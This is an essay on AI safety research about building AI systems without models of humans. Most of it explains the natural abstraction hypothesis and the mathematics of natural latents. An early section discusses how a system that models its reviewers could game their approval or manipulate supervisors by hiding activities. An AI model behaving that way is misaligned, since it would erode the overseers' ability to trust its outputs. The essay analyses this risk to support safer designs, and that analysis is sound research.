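# Natural Abstractions as a Route to Shared Concepts Without Modeling Humans

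## Why a system with no model of people still has to be understood by them

Human models are the parts of an AI system that represent or predict how people think, judge or prefer. Nearly all widely used AI systems have them. A chatbot learns from text people wrote and ratings people gave, and it could hardly do well at either without learning a lot about the writers and raters. Some AI safety researchers would like to see systems without human models. Such a system would learn one subject, like chess or the properties of materials, and its developers would keep it from learning about people.

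People would still have to use what the system produced. An engineer who receives a recipe for a new alloy must be able to read it, check it and decide whether the alloy is worth making. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a wide variety of capable learners in the same environment come to use approximately the same high-level concepts. If this is true, a system with no model of people could state its results in concepts it formed by studying its subject, and people who know the subject could understand the results because they would already have those concepts.

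### The case for leaving people out

Human values are hard to write down, so most safety proposals have the system learn them from what people say, do or approve of. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), urged caution about this approach and called for more practical work on systems without human models. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures for finding that out, such as asking whether they approve of an outcome. A human model captures the procedures. A system that pursues approval hard enough can get it without achieving what people want on reflection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

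Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a mass transit system for a new city. Developers want a very capable AI system to design the network, but they are not certain that it is safe. They run it in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, first on data from an invented city and then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics, and the developers must decide whether to go ahead with the real city. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more readily if the system had no model of humans, because looking good would then be better evidence that the designs are good.

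As a made-up example, suppose the system produces 100 designs, half of them sound, and reviewers approve 45 of the 50 sound ones. If the system has no information about the reviewers, perhaps 5 of the 50 flawed designs happen to look good to them too, so 45 of the 50 approved designs, or 90 percent, are sound. If the system has learned what reviewers like, perhaps 40 of the flawed designs look good, so only 45 of the 85 approved designs, about 53 percent, are sound. The reviewers are equally careful in both cases, but their approval is weaker evidence that a design is sound when the system has learned what they like.

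Kumar and Garrabrant say the reviewers need an independent audit, in which the judgment that checks a design shares as little information as possible with the process that produced it. They compare a system with a human model to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, so that a high score increasingly reflects skill at taking exams. Removing the human model does not make the audit fully independent, because developers will reject designs that look wrong in the sandbox and alter the system. After many rounds, they may have selected a version whose flaws they cannot see. But this selection pressure acts only between versions, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect it to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that can tailor every design to its reviewers.

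The argument also assumes that both systems are equally good at designing transit. This is a strong assumption, and independence helps only a system that is competent at its subject. Suppose that without a human model only 10 designs in 100 are sound, and that reviewers still approve nine in ten of the sound designs and one in ten of the flawed ones. They will approve 9 sound designs and 9 flawed ones, so an approved design is as likely to be flawed as sound.

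A good psychological model of its supervisors would also make it much easier for a system to manipulate them, whether by hiding an activity or by talking them into something. Kumar and Garrabrant think designs that model people are close to designs that manipulate them, so a small departure from the intended system could turn one into the other. Ordinary bugs are similarly more dangerous in a system that models people. A sign error in the objective of a puzzle-solving system makes it bad at puzzles, but the same error in a system that pursues human preferences could make it work against those preferences. An accurate record of what people value would also give a hostile outsider something to threaten.

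The idea is older than their essay. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modeling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. According to the entry, such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, and good enough for some achievements of great consequence. Building one might require reliably detecting whenever the AI starts to model a person, or even something people have partly shaped, which includes almost everything in a city.

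### What it would cost

Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. Transit is for people, so the task of planning it contains information about them, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever set them. It is also unclear how to use a restricted system well, because someone has to turn a vague wish into an exact task, and exact tasks tend to leave out things that people care about. Even superb theorem proving would not by itself make the future go well. For some jobs, modeling humans may be the best way to perform well. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to model humans, because if it is worth doing at all, it is worth doing very well.

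Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, accepted most of their reasoning but rejected the recommendation. He argued that an AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain, so ten bits leave about one behavior in a thousand. The most useful systems will be the ones that take in and correctly interpret the most bits, and a system with that much information about what people want has a human model. Developers who refuse the information therefore limit how useful their system can be. Shah thought this would be workable only if governments and companies coordinated very strongly, or if one developer was far ahead of the rest. A commenter on the Arbital entry had doubted, for much the same reason, that anyone would give up so much capability for safety.

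Shah and Garrabrant's 2021 debate on the question dealt mostly with another drawback, the loss of human oversight. A supervisor can grade a system on its results alone or also on the reasoning that led to them. Grading reasoning reveals much more about the grader than grading results in physics needs to, because nobody has a neutral rule for acceptable reasoning, and the system will pick up whatever the grades reveal. A strict ban on human models therefore rules out one of the main ways of correcting how a system thinks. Garrabrant granted this but argued that a ban could make systems easier to inspect. An inspector who looks inside a system might learn to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, which seemed to him far easier than telling innocent thoughts about people from manipulative ones.

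Their final views were fairly close. Both thought restricted systems alone were unlikely to be enough, though Shah had more hope for the alternatives. He mostly accepted that a restricted system would be less risky at somewhat above human ability, but he feared it more at much greater ability, since a system with its own goals would have reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. He also favored steering AI toward physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. His example of success was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. On this evidence, the case for leaving people out is good for bounded technical subjects, where developers can say what they want without describing human preferences, but poor for anything like a general assistant.

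### The interface problem

The independent audit also requires that the reviewers be able to read the design, which the transit example does not address. The designs in that example come with arguments and metrics, but it is unclear how a system with no model of humans could identify which arguments a planner could follow.

Sometimes developers can avoid the difficulty by fixing the form of the answer in advance. AlphaFold gives positions for the atoms of a protein, and a chess program gives a legal move. Neither needs a model of its readers, because the designers chose a format that chemists or chess players already used. This works as long as the answer fits the format. A chess move is easy to read but doesn't show the reason for it, and a system that discovered a new kind of regularity in materials would have no way to express it in a format chosen beforehand.

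For anything more open-ended, the obvious remedy is to train the system to be intelligible, but that training gives it information about people. Developers could give the system examples of good explanations, but people wrote those examples, so a system that learns to produce more like them is learning how people explain things. Developers could instead reward the system whenever readers report that they have understood. It would then learn what readers find clear, which overlaps heavily with what they find convincing. The developers would be in the same position as the transit reviewers, approving explanations from a system that had learned which explanations they like. The interface problem is that a restricted system is useful only if its output is intelligible, but training it to be intelligible seems to put back the human model that its developers deliberately left out.

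### Natural abstraction as a way out

Suppose a neural network receives photographs of bananas and has to predict how each banana will taste. It turns every photograph into a list of numbers, and the lists for green bananas resemble one another more than they resemble the lists for brown ones. The lists and this pattern of similarities are the network's representation. No pixel records ripeness, but ripeness explains the color, spots, softness and sweetness together. A latent variable, or latent, is a quantity that a model does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. A concept is a latent, or a range of its values, that a learner relies on repeatedly, as a shopper relies on "ripe" when choosing fruit, planning breakfast or deciding what to throw away.

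The network in this example has learned about fruit but nothing about shoppers. If it has learned the same concept of ripeness that shoppers use, it can label a banana as ripe and a shopper will know what to do with that label, even though nobody trained the network on what shoppers understand. The interface problem would disappear to the extent that other concepts are like ripeness.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth set out the hypothesis and a plan for testing it. He wanted a way to translate between human concepts, the concepts of other systems such as neural networks, and the physical world that both describe. Human values concern trees, cars and other people, but a list of particles doesn't identify any of these. He divided the hypothesis into parts that could be true or false separately.

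One part, which he calls abstractability, is about the world. For most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system contains everything relevant to predicting what happens far away from it. Billions of things, such as the phase of the moon, could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a hill, but in practice controlling about a dozen is enough to make the speed repeatable. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives the more extreme example of an apple, which has roughly 10^25 degrees of freedom when described atom by atom, though a handful of variables such as position and momentum are enough for many purposes.

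Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of differently built learners find and use approximately the same summaries. Wentworth hoped to settle much of this part by proving theorems, and he and David Lorell later proposed a mathematical definition of these summaries, the natural latent. The remaining part, human-compatibility, is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

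*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates convergence into several claims. One is that learners all draw on the same limited pool of concepts. They might still draw different concepts from it, so another claim is that a general-purpose learner can pick up any concept in the pool once it becomes relevant, as someone from a hot country grasps what snow is after seeing it a few times. A further claim is that the pool is roughly discrete, meaning that its concepts do not shade into one another. A learner could in principle describe a turning gear by its speed, its temperature, or any weighted sum of the two. If every weighting were equally natural, two learners could hold slightly different concepts and never find out.

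If concepts are discrete, a restricted system could share a vocabulary with people, because a rough indication of a concept would be enough to pick it out. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth offered human language as evidence. People learn what a new word means from a few examples, which they could not do if the word might refer to any of the countless possible arrangements of matter.

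Other commenters in the same discussion were less sure. Languages, cultures and academic fields divide the world into different concepts, although the people in them have nearly identical brains. One commenter recalled that Western anthropologists had great trouble understanding traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress against a reference island that may be imaginary. Some of the anthropologists took it for a place to land in an emergency. Another commenter thought the hypothesis more plausible for "trees" than for "justice", because the concept of justice probably depends on human instincts and history as well as on the thing it describes. That objection matters less for a restricted system, because it would work on alloys and proteins, and its developers would not want it to have views on justice.

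*Natural abstractions*, an entry in Shallow Review's survey of AI safety research, puts the number of full-time researchers working directly on the hypothesis at between one and ten.

### Four questions

Whether natural abstractions could solve the interface problem depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Do learners converge? If two networks trained separately on the same subject end up with different concepts, there is no reason to expect a person to share the concepts of either. Researchers at MIT reported growing agreement among capable networks and proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the claim that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. EPFL, in *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?*, describes newer work by its own researchers, who question what the similarity scores behind that claim measure.

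2. Is the world the cause? Two networks that learned from the same photographs and captions may agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes the general point that agreement among similar learners under similar pressures does not show that their concepts belong to the world. A restricted system would have little or no human-made data, so any agreement that came from such data would be lost to it.

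3. Are people included? Machines could converge with one another on concepts that no person has. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that the hypothesis does not require people to use every natural abstraction, and that a larger system may track things in more detail than a human mind can manage.

4. Does sharing a concept suffice for understanding? The banana network might contain ripeness as one direction among thousands in its lists of numbers, with nothing to mark it as ripeness. Someone would have to find it and attach the word. And a plan that used only familiar concepts could still combine so many of them that no reader was able to check it.

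## The view that the environment fixes the concepts

On one view, the environment largely determines which concepts a learner forms. A neural network and a shopper who both learn to predict the properties of bananas would therefore both form the concept of ripeness.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the most exact statement of this view. It defines a kind of latent that one agent can always translate into another agent's terms, if the other agent makes the same predictions and can explain them. It also proves that no other kind of latent has this guarantee.

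### Same predictions, different concepts

Any such proof has to deal with the fact that two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world and have completely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth gave a simple example in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024). Alice treats a long series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large neural network. Whenever they try to set up a bet, they find they would offer roughly the same odds. But Alice's model contains a quantity she calls the bias, and Bob's contains a great many unlabeled connection weights.

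A restricted system for alloys could be in Bob's position. It might predict every strength test as well as a metallurgist and still contain nothing that corresponds to grain size or carbon content, so accurate predictions alone would not make its output intelligible.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for a property that Alice could check in her own latent and that would guarantee it is a function of Bob's. One quantity is a function of another when anyone who knows the second can work out the first. For instance, the month is a function of the date, but not the reverse. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, Bob already has all the information he needs to understand her, even if he has never used her concept.

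### Mediation and redundancy

Their standard example is two chunks of gas, far apart in a sealed container at equilibrium. Each chunk contains an enormous number of molecules, and its state is the list of their positions and velocities. An observer who has not yet measured anything is unsure of the temperature, so each chunk carries information about the other. If one turns out to be hot, the other is probably hot too.

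Now tell the observer the temperature. The state of one chunk no longer helps to predict the state of the other, because the chaotic motion of the molecules has wiped out any finer connection between them. This is mediation: the parts are independent of one another once the observer knows the latent. The observer could also have found the temperature very precisely by measuring either chunk alone, which is redundancy. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent, and the temperature of the gas does so to a very good approximation. (Whether temperature is really a fact about the gas alone is a matter of dispute.)

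Many other latents satisfy only one of the conditions. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), an earlier presentation of the theory, gives the example of a single bit recording whether the gas is above 50°C. This bit is redundant because it can be determined from either chunk, but it doesn't mediate. An observer who knows only that the gas is above 50°C and then finds that one chunk is at 80°C has learned a lot about the other chunk. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk does mediate, since someone who has the list can learn nothing more from that chunk, but it isn't redundant because nobody could reconstruct it from the second chunk. A natural latent must include everything the parts share, even partially, but can include only what they share fully, which leaves little room for its contents to vary.

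Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theory defines two errors, both measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one flip of a fair coin. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. The redundancy error of a latent is the uncertainty about it that remains once only one of the parts is known. I(A; B | C) is the information that A and B carry about each other once C is known. The mediation error is the information that the parts still carry about each other once the latent is known. Both errors are zero for an exact natural latent.

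### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if one latent over a set of parts mediates and another over the same parts is redundant, then the redundant latent is a function of the mediator.

*Natural Latents: The Math* compares the mediator to a pipe between the two parts. Information can get from one part to the other only through the pipe. A redundant latent is information present at both ends, so it must have gone through the pipe, and someone watching the pipe can read it there.

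In the exact case with two parts, X₁ and X₂, there is a short proof that the redundant latent R is a function of the mediator M. Because R is redundant, it can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. Because M mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of M is fixed, and so are the two answers. But two independent quantities that always agree can't vary. If each answer were "hot" half the time and "cold" half the time, independence would make them disagree half the time. So for any given value of M, R has only one possible value.

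Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version with a series of diagrams, but a little algebra gives the same bound. Someone who knows M is still uncertain about R by H(R | M) bits. If they then learn X₁, at most H(R | X₁) bits remain, since knowing M as well as X₁ cannot increase the uncertainty. The reduction in uncertainty is the information X₁ gives about R beyond what M gave.

To bound this amount, note that X₁ can't give more information about R than about R and X₂ together. The information it gives about X₂ is I(X₁; X₂ | M), which is the mediation error. After that, someone who knows X₂ has at most H(R | X₂) bits of uncertainty about R left for X₁ to remove. Adding the pieces gives

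H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The uncertainty about R given M is at most the mediation error plus twice the larger of the two redundancy errors. Small errors therefore leave little uncertainty, and if all the errors are zero there is none, as in the exact theorem. With more than two parts, the bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell advise grouping observations into a few large chunks, such as treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two sets of 500.

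### The translation theorem

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two variables, X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice doesn't know what Bob's latent is. By the translation theorem, she can guarantee that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" half follows at once from the theorem about mediators. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates, so his determines hers.

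The "only if" half follows from two latents Bob could be using. His latent could be all of X₁, which is allowed because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in this case, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone. Bob's latent could equally be X₂, so she must also be able to compute hers from X₂ alone. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If Alice's latent fails it, at least one Bob who meets all the assumptions can't work out what she means.

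In the gas example, Bob could have memorized every molecule in one chunk without ever thinking about temperature, and he could still calculate the temperature from those molecules. If his latent is instead the temperature, the pressure and the result of an unrelated die roll, he only has to ignore the extra parts. The guarantee holds in only one direction, so Alice may be unable to reconstruct Bob's die roll. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so they contain the same information under different names.

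A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains its information, and the largest redundant latent. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) gives the example of the bias of a die rolled 2,000 times. The bias is the smallest summary of everything in the first 1,000 rolls that is relevant to the second 1,000. It is also the largest piece of information that an observer could calculate separately from each set of rolls.

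### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which for coin flips is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and takes the median of those flips.

The two batches are X₁ and X₂. The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent. Carol can determine it with certainty from the first batch and nearly always from the second, since a coin that favors heads will usually show more heads in both. If the coin is very close to fair, the batches may disagree.

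They calculate that the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. A rough check gives almost the same figure. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is in real doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The chance of that is about 0.06, and in those cases Carol has close to one bit of uncertainty.

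The mediation error is zero, so the theorem gives a bound of twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Someone who knows only the bias is uncertain about Carol's median by at most that much, out of the one bit of uncertainty Carol had before flipping. The first batch determines the median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is also zero, and the inequality with three separate terms gives a tighter bound of 0.058 bits.

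The coin also shows how a latent can fail by being too precise. The exact proportion of heads in all 2,000 flips does not serve as well as the bias, because anyone who knows it and sees the first batch can subtract to find exactly how many heads are in the second. The batches are then no longer independent. *Natural Latents: The Math* makes this point with a die. The last digits of the exact proportion depend on chance in these particular flips and give an observer no information about the coin.

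### When no exact natural latent exists

Natural latents don't always exist, and a little noise is enough to rule out an exact one. For example, two fair bits might agree 90 percent of the time because one is a copy of the other received over a noisy line. An exact natural latent would have to be computable from either bit alone, with the same result each time. But all four combinations of the bits occur, so the result for each value of the first bit must match the results for both values of the second. The latent must therefore be a constant. A constant can't explain why the bits tend to agree, so it doesn't mediate between them.

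Approximate latents are available, but they are not very good ones.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error from first bit | Redundancy error from second bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit itself | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden bit of which both are noisy copies | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If Alice uses the first bit as her latent and Bob uses the second, both latents mediate exactly, and neither agent has made a mistake. But Bob can guess the value of Alice's latent only 90 percent of the time, so 0.47 of its one bit remains uncertain to him. If Alice used a constant instead, there would be no misunderstanding, but only because her latent would carry no information. In the third row, the hidden bit differs from each of the observed bits about 5 percent of the time, which accounts for their 10 percent disagreement.

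*Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects this failure to two results from the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner measured the largest quantity that two observers can each compute with certainty from their own data, which is zero for the noisy bits. Aaron Wyner measured the least information about the data that an exact mediator can have, which here is 0.873 bits. The information the noisy bits carry about each other lies between these values, at 0.531 bits. An exact natural latent exists only when all three numbers are equal, and one percent noise is enough to make them differ.

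The theory therefore has to be about approximate latents, and a sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), works out how good they can be when the two parts follow a joint bell-curve distribution. A latent that explains all the agreement between two such parts has a redundancy error that rises toward half a bit as the parts become more alike, and it drops to zero only when they are identical. A compromise does better. When the correlation between the parts is 0.8, leaving just 0.05 bits of their agreement unexplained cuts the redundancy error from 0.42 bits to 0.26. But when the parts are nearly identical, no latent can bring the larger of the two errors below about a fifth of a bit. (The sequel counts only the uncertainty that the other part would resolve. Wentworth and Lorell's measure is never smaller than this, so the floor applies to theirs as well.)

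The same half bit appears with a die. If Alice and Bob each see a separate long run of rolls, adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which gives her half a bit of information however long the runs were.

How much this matters depends on how much information the parts share. Two single flips of a biased coin have no good natural latent, because two flips give too little information about the bias. With two longer runs of flips, the shared information about the bias grows while the half bit stays the same size, so the half bit becomes small by comparison. The theory works best when several parts of a system each carry plenty of evidence about the same thing, as with the temperature of a gas, and worst when each observer has only a few noisy clues.

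### What this offers a restricted system

Redundancy and mediation depend only on a latent, the parts of the world it describes, and the system's predictions about those parts. A system could therefore check its own latents against both conditions without modeling humans.

A system that studies steel can use data from steel alone to test whether a latent it often uses is approximately natural. For two samples cut from opposite ends of an ingot, the latent qualifies if the system can estimate it from either sample alone and get nearly the same value, and if, once the system has that value, measurements of one sample no longer improve its predictions about the other. By the translation theorem, any metallurgist who makes the same predictions about the two samples and can fully explain why they resemble each other already has the information in this latent, even if that metallurgist comes from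 another century or another planet.

This check gives the system no information about people, whereas training on readers' reports does. The theorem applies to every reader who meets the assumptions, so the system needs no information about which of them will read its output. The "only if" half is also useful because it identifies the latents without this guarantee. A particular engineer might still understand one of those latents, but confirming that would require information about the engineer.

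Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents. They make a similar suggestion to scientists, who cannot know what concepts a future theory will use. If an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them, then a natural latent from the old theory will be a function of the new theory's latents. Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity in roughly this way.

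### What the theorem assumes about the reader

The first assumption is that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts in question. This might not hold for a restricted system, since people would build one largely in the hope that it would predict better than they can. But the steel system and the metallurgist could disagree about exotic alloys and still agree about two ends of an ordinary ingot.

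A harder problem is that two agents will rarely agree exactly even on those. The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but a participant in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that it has no version for errors in agreement. Wentworth had shown why in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In the example, a channel takes in a million random bits and puts out another million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 10^15.

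Alice's and Bob's predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure, compared with the million bits in the channel. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, which has a million bits of information about the channel, while Bob's is a constant, which has none. Each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit for the agent who uses it.

Some commenters thought this was the right result, because Alice and Bob have very different beliefs about the channel. A single short paper can likewise turn a neuroscientist from one theory of the brain to another. On this reading, the example is evidence against the measure of disagreement and doesn't show that a person and an AI system that learned from similar evidence would end up so far apart. Wentworth later proved that one natural latent, which an agent builds by redrawing each part once at random given the others, stays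 similar when the predictions are similar. But Wentworth called the bound mediocre because it loosens as the number of parts grows.

Other mathematical results on this question are mixed. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, studies world models with hidden states that take in actions and assign probabilities to observations. Ordinary models of this type sometimes have no common structure, even approximately. Linear models, however, have states that are vectors and change by linear rules. If two of these behave almost alike and neither is larger than it needs to be, both map onto one common model with an error proportional to the difference in their behavior. Cifuentes proves a similar result, under further conditions, for models in which the last state, action and observation fix the next state. These proofs do not show whether neural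 networks contain either of these two kinds of model, and only the last kind has any experimental support so far.

The second assumption is that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected in 2023 that the choice of parts can create or destroy redundancy. Suppose that two particles on a line are always either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If the parts are the two positions, you can tell the side from either one. But a physicist might just as well describe the pair by its center of mass and the distance between the particles. You can then tell the side from the center of mass but not from the distance, so the information is no longer redundant, even though only the description has changed.

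Wentworth replied that the universe has a strongly preferred division into parts because physical influences are local. He argued that a description mixing five distant patches of space is unnatural, and that no creature's senses would produce it. One critic answered that a center of mass also mixes distant particles, and physicists use it all the time. The 2025 theorem doesn't settle this argument because it assumes that the agents have agreed on the parts. For a restricted system, that assumption may be mild. Anybody would treat two samples of steel as separate parts, but it is less obvious how to divide a protein or a chess position.

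The third assumption is that the reader's own latents mediate, meaning that they explain all the interaction between the parts. Someone who thinks of a gas only as hot or cold doesn't meet this assumption and couldn't work out the temperature from those concepts. The guarantee applies to readers who already understand the subject well enough to account for what they see.

### What remains unproved

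None of these theorems shows that learners will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell say this question was not the main focus of their paper, but they offer two intuitive reasons to expect it. A system that has to pass information through a narrow channel to make its predictions should favor the smallest mediator. A system that has to keep working when some of its inputs are missing or wrong should favor information it can get from many places. Both reasons seem plausible, but a proof would have to account for how learning works, and the theorems only cover what a latent contains. A commenter on the 2023 critique made a similar point and called for more attention to learning theory, which studies how much data and computation it takes to learn a concept.

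The theorems don't show that translation is practical, either. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, then Bob has the information he needs, but the calculation might be too hard for him. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrated this with a cryptographic function that scrambles a message easily but is practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the theorems' measures treat the two as equivalent, but someone who has only the scrambled one can't read it. They argued that a full theory would have to cover how a system encodes its abstractions as well as what information they contain. Wentworth fully agreed and was already working on this. The 2025 theorems still cover only information, so a metallurgist who has the information in a system's latent might need years to extract it.

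No one has proved that human minds meet the conditions, either. People may not have latents that mediate between the parts a system has chosen, and their concepts may not be natural latents at all. Another commenter on the critique asked about the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor are three objects, but nobody could tell that from the sweater alone. Three is about as universal as concepts get, yet it is hard to see which parts of the room would each contain it.

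The later work answered some of the 2023 criticism. Chan, Lang and Jenner had objected that the main results held only in an infinite limit, such as infinite distance, whereas useful abstractions are finite. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but information about it is lost in noise long before it reaches another galaxy. They also found that several of the central arguments were only sketches. Wentworth accepted both points and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than expected. The 2025 theorems apply to finite systems, have full proofs and quantify the error, as in the example with Carol's coin. Theorems could not answer the critics' broader worry that the hypothesis is mostly a claim about the real world and that its author had run few experiments.

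### Condensation

Condensation, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, is a rival to natural latents, or perhaps a generalization of them. A natural latent is a single summary of whatever a system's parts share, but many things share different features with different neighbors. For example, two oaks share more with each other than either shares with a pine, and all three share something as trees. Condensation allows a separate latent for every group of observations, and each latent belongs to exactly the observations it helps to explain.

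Each model then gets a score for every group, equal to the total information in all the latents connected to that group. Ideally, the score is no larger than the information in the group itself. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* illustrates this with 36 points on a plane that form four clusters, arranged in two pairs. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores perfectly on the first point and very badly on a late one, because explaining the late point requires all the points before it. A model with one latent for each cluster's center, one for each pair's center and one for the shape that all the clusters share does much better on most groups. Its score is still imperfect, since a single point doesn't locate the center of its cluster exactly. A perfect score requires a single observation to determine every latent above it, which is a strict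 form of redundancy.

If two models both score perfectly, each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other together with the latents for all the larger groups that contain it. The summary shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this, in which there is a single latent at the top and none below it. In the more general case, concepts match only in combination with the broader concepts above them, so what one model represents as a fact about oaks, another might partly represent as a fact about trees.

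Abram Demski, who reviewed the theory in *Condensation* (2025), thinks its goals and methods resemble those of natural latents. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski contrasts condensation with ordinary compression, which also makes information smaller but mixes it all together. Condensation sorts the information into separate pieces, so that someone with a typical question needs to look at only a few. That would be valuable in a restricted system, because an engineer asking why an alloy cracks should not have to decode everything the system has learned about metals.

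## The view that shared concepts depend on what the learners have in common

The theorems about natural latents show when one agent can translate another's concepts, but they don't show that learners will form those concepts. On a second view, whether they do depends mostly on the learners, and two learners will share a concept if they have similar senses, constraints and goals. If so, a restricted system seems less likely to share human concepts, because its developers deliberately make it unlike people.

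### Four conditions

Alfred Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because they are alike. Harwood also asks when a failure to share concepts would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis, and finds that its defenders would probably explain away one kind of failure after another.

Suppose two otherwise identical systems explore the same place, one with a color camera and the other with a black-and-white one. Only the first would form the concept "blue", but this difference would not count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper from MIT, acknowledges the same limit on its own claim. Touch conveys an object's shape but not its color, so networks with different sensors may never arrive at identical representations.

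Experience matters too. Someone who has lived only on North Sentinel Island, whose people avoid the outside world, has no concept of a laptop. Physical limits also matter, since a tarantula could not learn the concept of Bulgaria from any number of lectures on Bulgarian history. Harwood's fourth condition, similar goals, is the most controversial, and Harwood uses a small game to isolate it.

### The pixel game

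The board is a grid of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. An agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the color of the pixel under the cursor. After a million steps it receives a score, and the board resets to a random pattern.

Harwood argues that shared concepts depend on learners having similar constraints, using the example of an agent, A, that gets a point for every black pixel in the top half of a grid and every white pixel in the bottom half. If using memory carries no penalty, A can play perfectly with a separate instruction for each color of each pixel, 72 in all. If long programs are penalized, A does better with four instructions: flip white pixels and skip black ones in the top half, and flip black pixels and skip white ones in the bottom half. The shorter program uses the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which the longer one works without.

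A second agent, B, has the same view of the board and the same pressure to keep its program short. B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the middle 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and B to form "rim" and "middle", although the agents differ only in their goals.

These concepts have little in common. Each half of the board contains 10 rim pixels and 8 middle ones, so knowing that a pixel is in the top half doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. The agents' target pictures agree on 18 of the 36 pixels. If A finished its picture perfectly and handed the board to B, B would have 18 points, the same score it could expect from an untouched random board.

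The game also removes nearly everything that the natural abstraction hypothesis relies on. If each pixel starts as an independent coin flip, no part of the board carries information about any other part, and the only natural latent over the starting board is a constant. There are about 34 billion ways to divide 36 pixels into two groups, and the starting colors give no reason to prefer any of them, though the layout of the grid makes some groups easier to describe than others. So the game shows how goals could determine which concepts an agent forms when its environment has little structure, but most environments have more. It is also a thought experiment, and Harwood predicts what the agents would learn but has not trained any.

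Agents can also communicate a concept they haven't converged on. Both agents know where the cursor is, so A could understand "rim" from a one-line definition. Similarly, an engineer reading the output of a restricted system might lack a concept only because it had never been useful before, and could learn it from a short definition.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth agreed in the comments that the systems must share most of their environment, but he thought different senses only raise the level of ability needed for convergence. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as their abilities grew.

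He rejected the other two conditions. He said one of the standard ways to prove him wrong would be to show that capable systems with different constraints or goals fail to converge. But he added that the goals must reward fairly general-purpose ability and the systems must acquire it.

Wentworth reasons that a fully general agent must be able to use nearly the whole discrete pool of natural abstractions. Weaker or narrower agents use subsets, and similar senses or goals lead them to similar subsets. The hypothesis predicts that even weak agents' concepts will come from the pool. An agent can reason without natural abstractions, for instance by simulating every particle, but it may then need exponentially more computation or data. It can also use concepts that don't fit the world and make mistakes. Wentworth therefore expects reasoning that is both efficient and correct to use natural abstractions.

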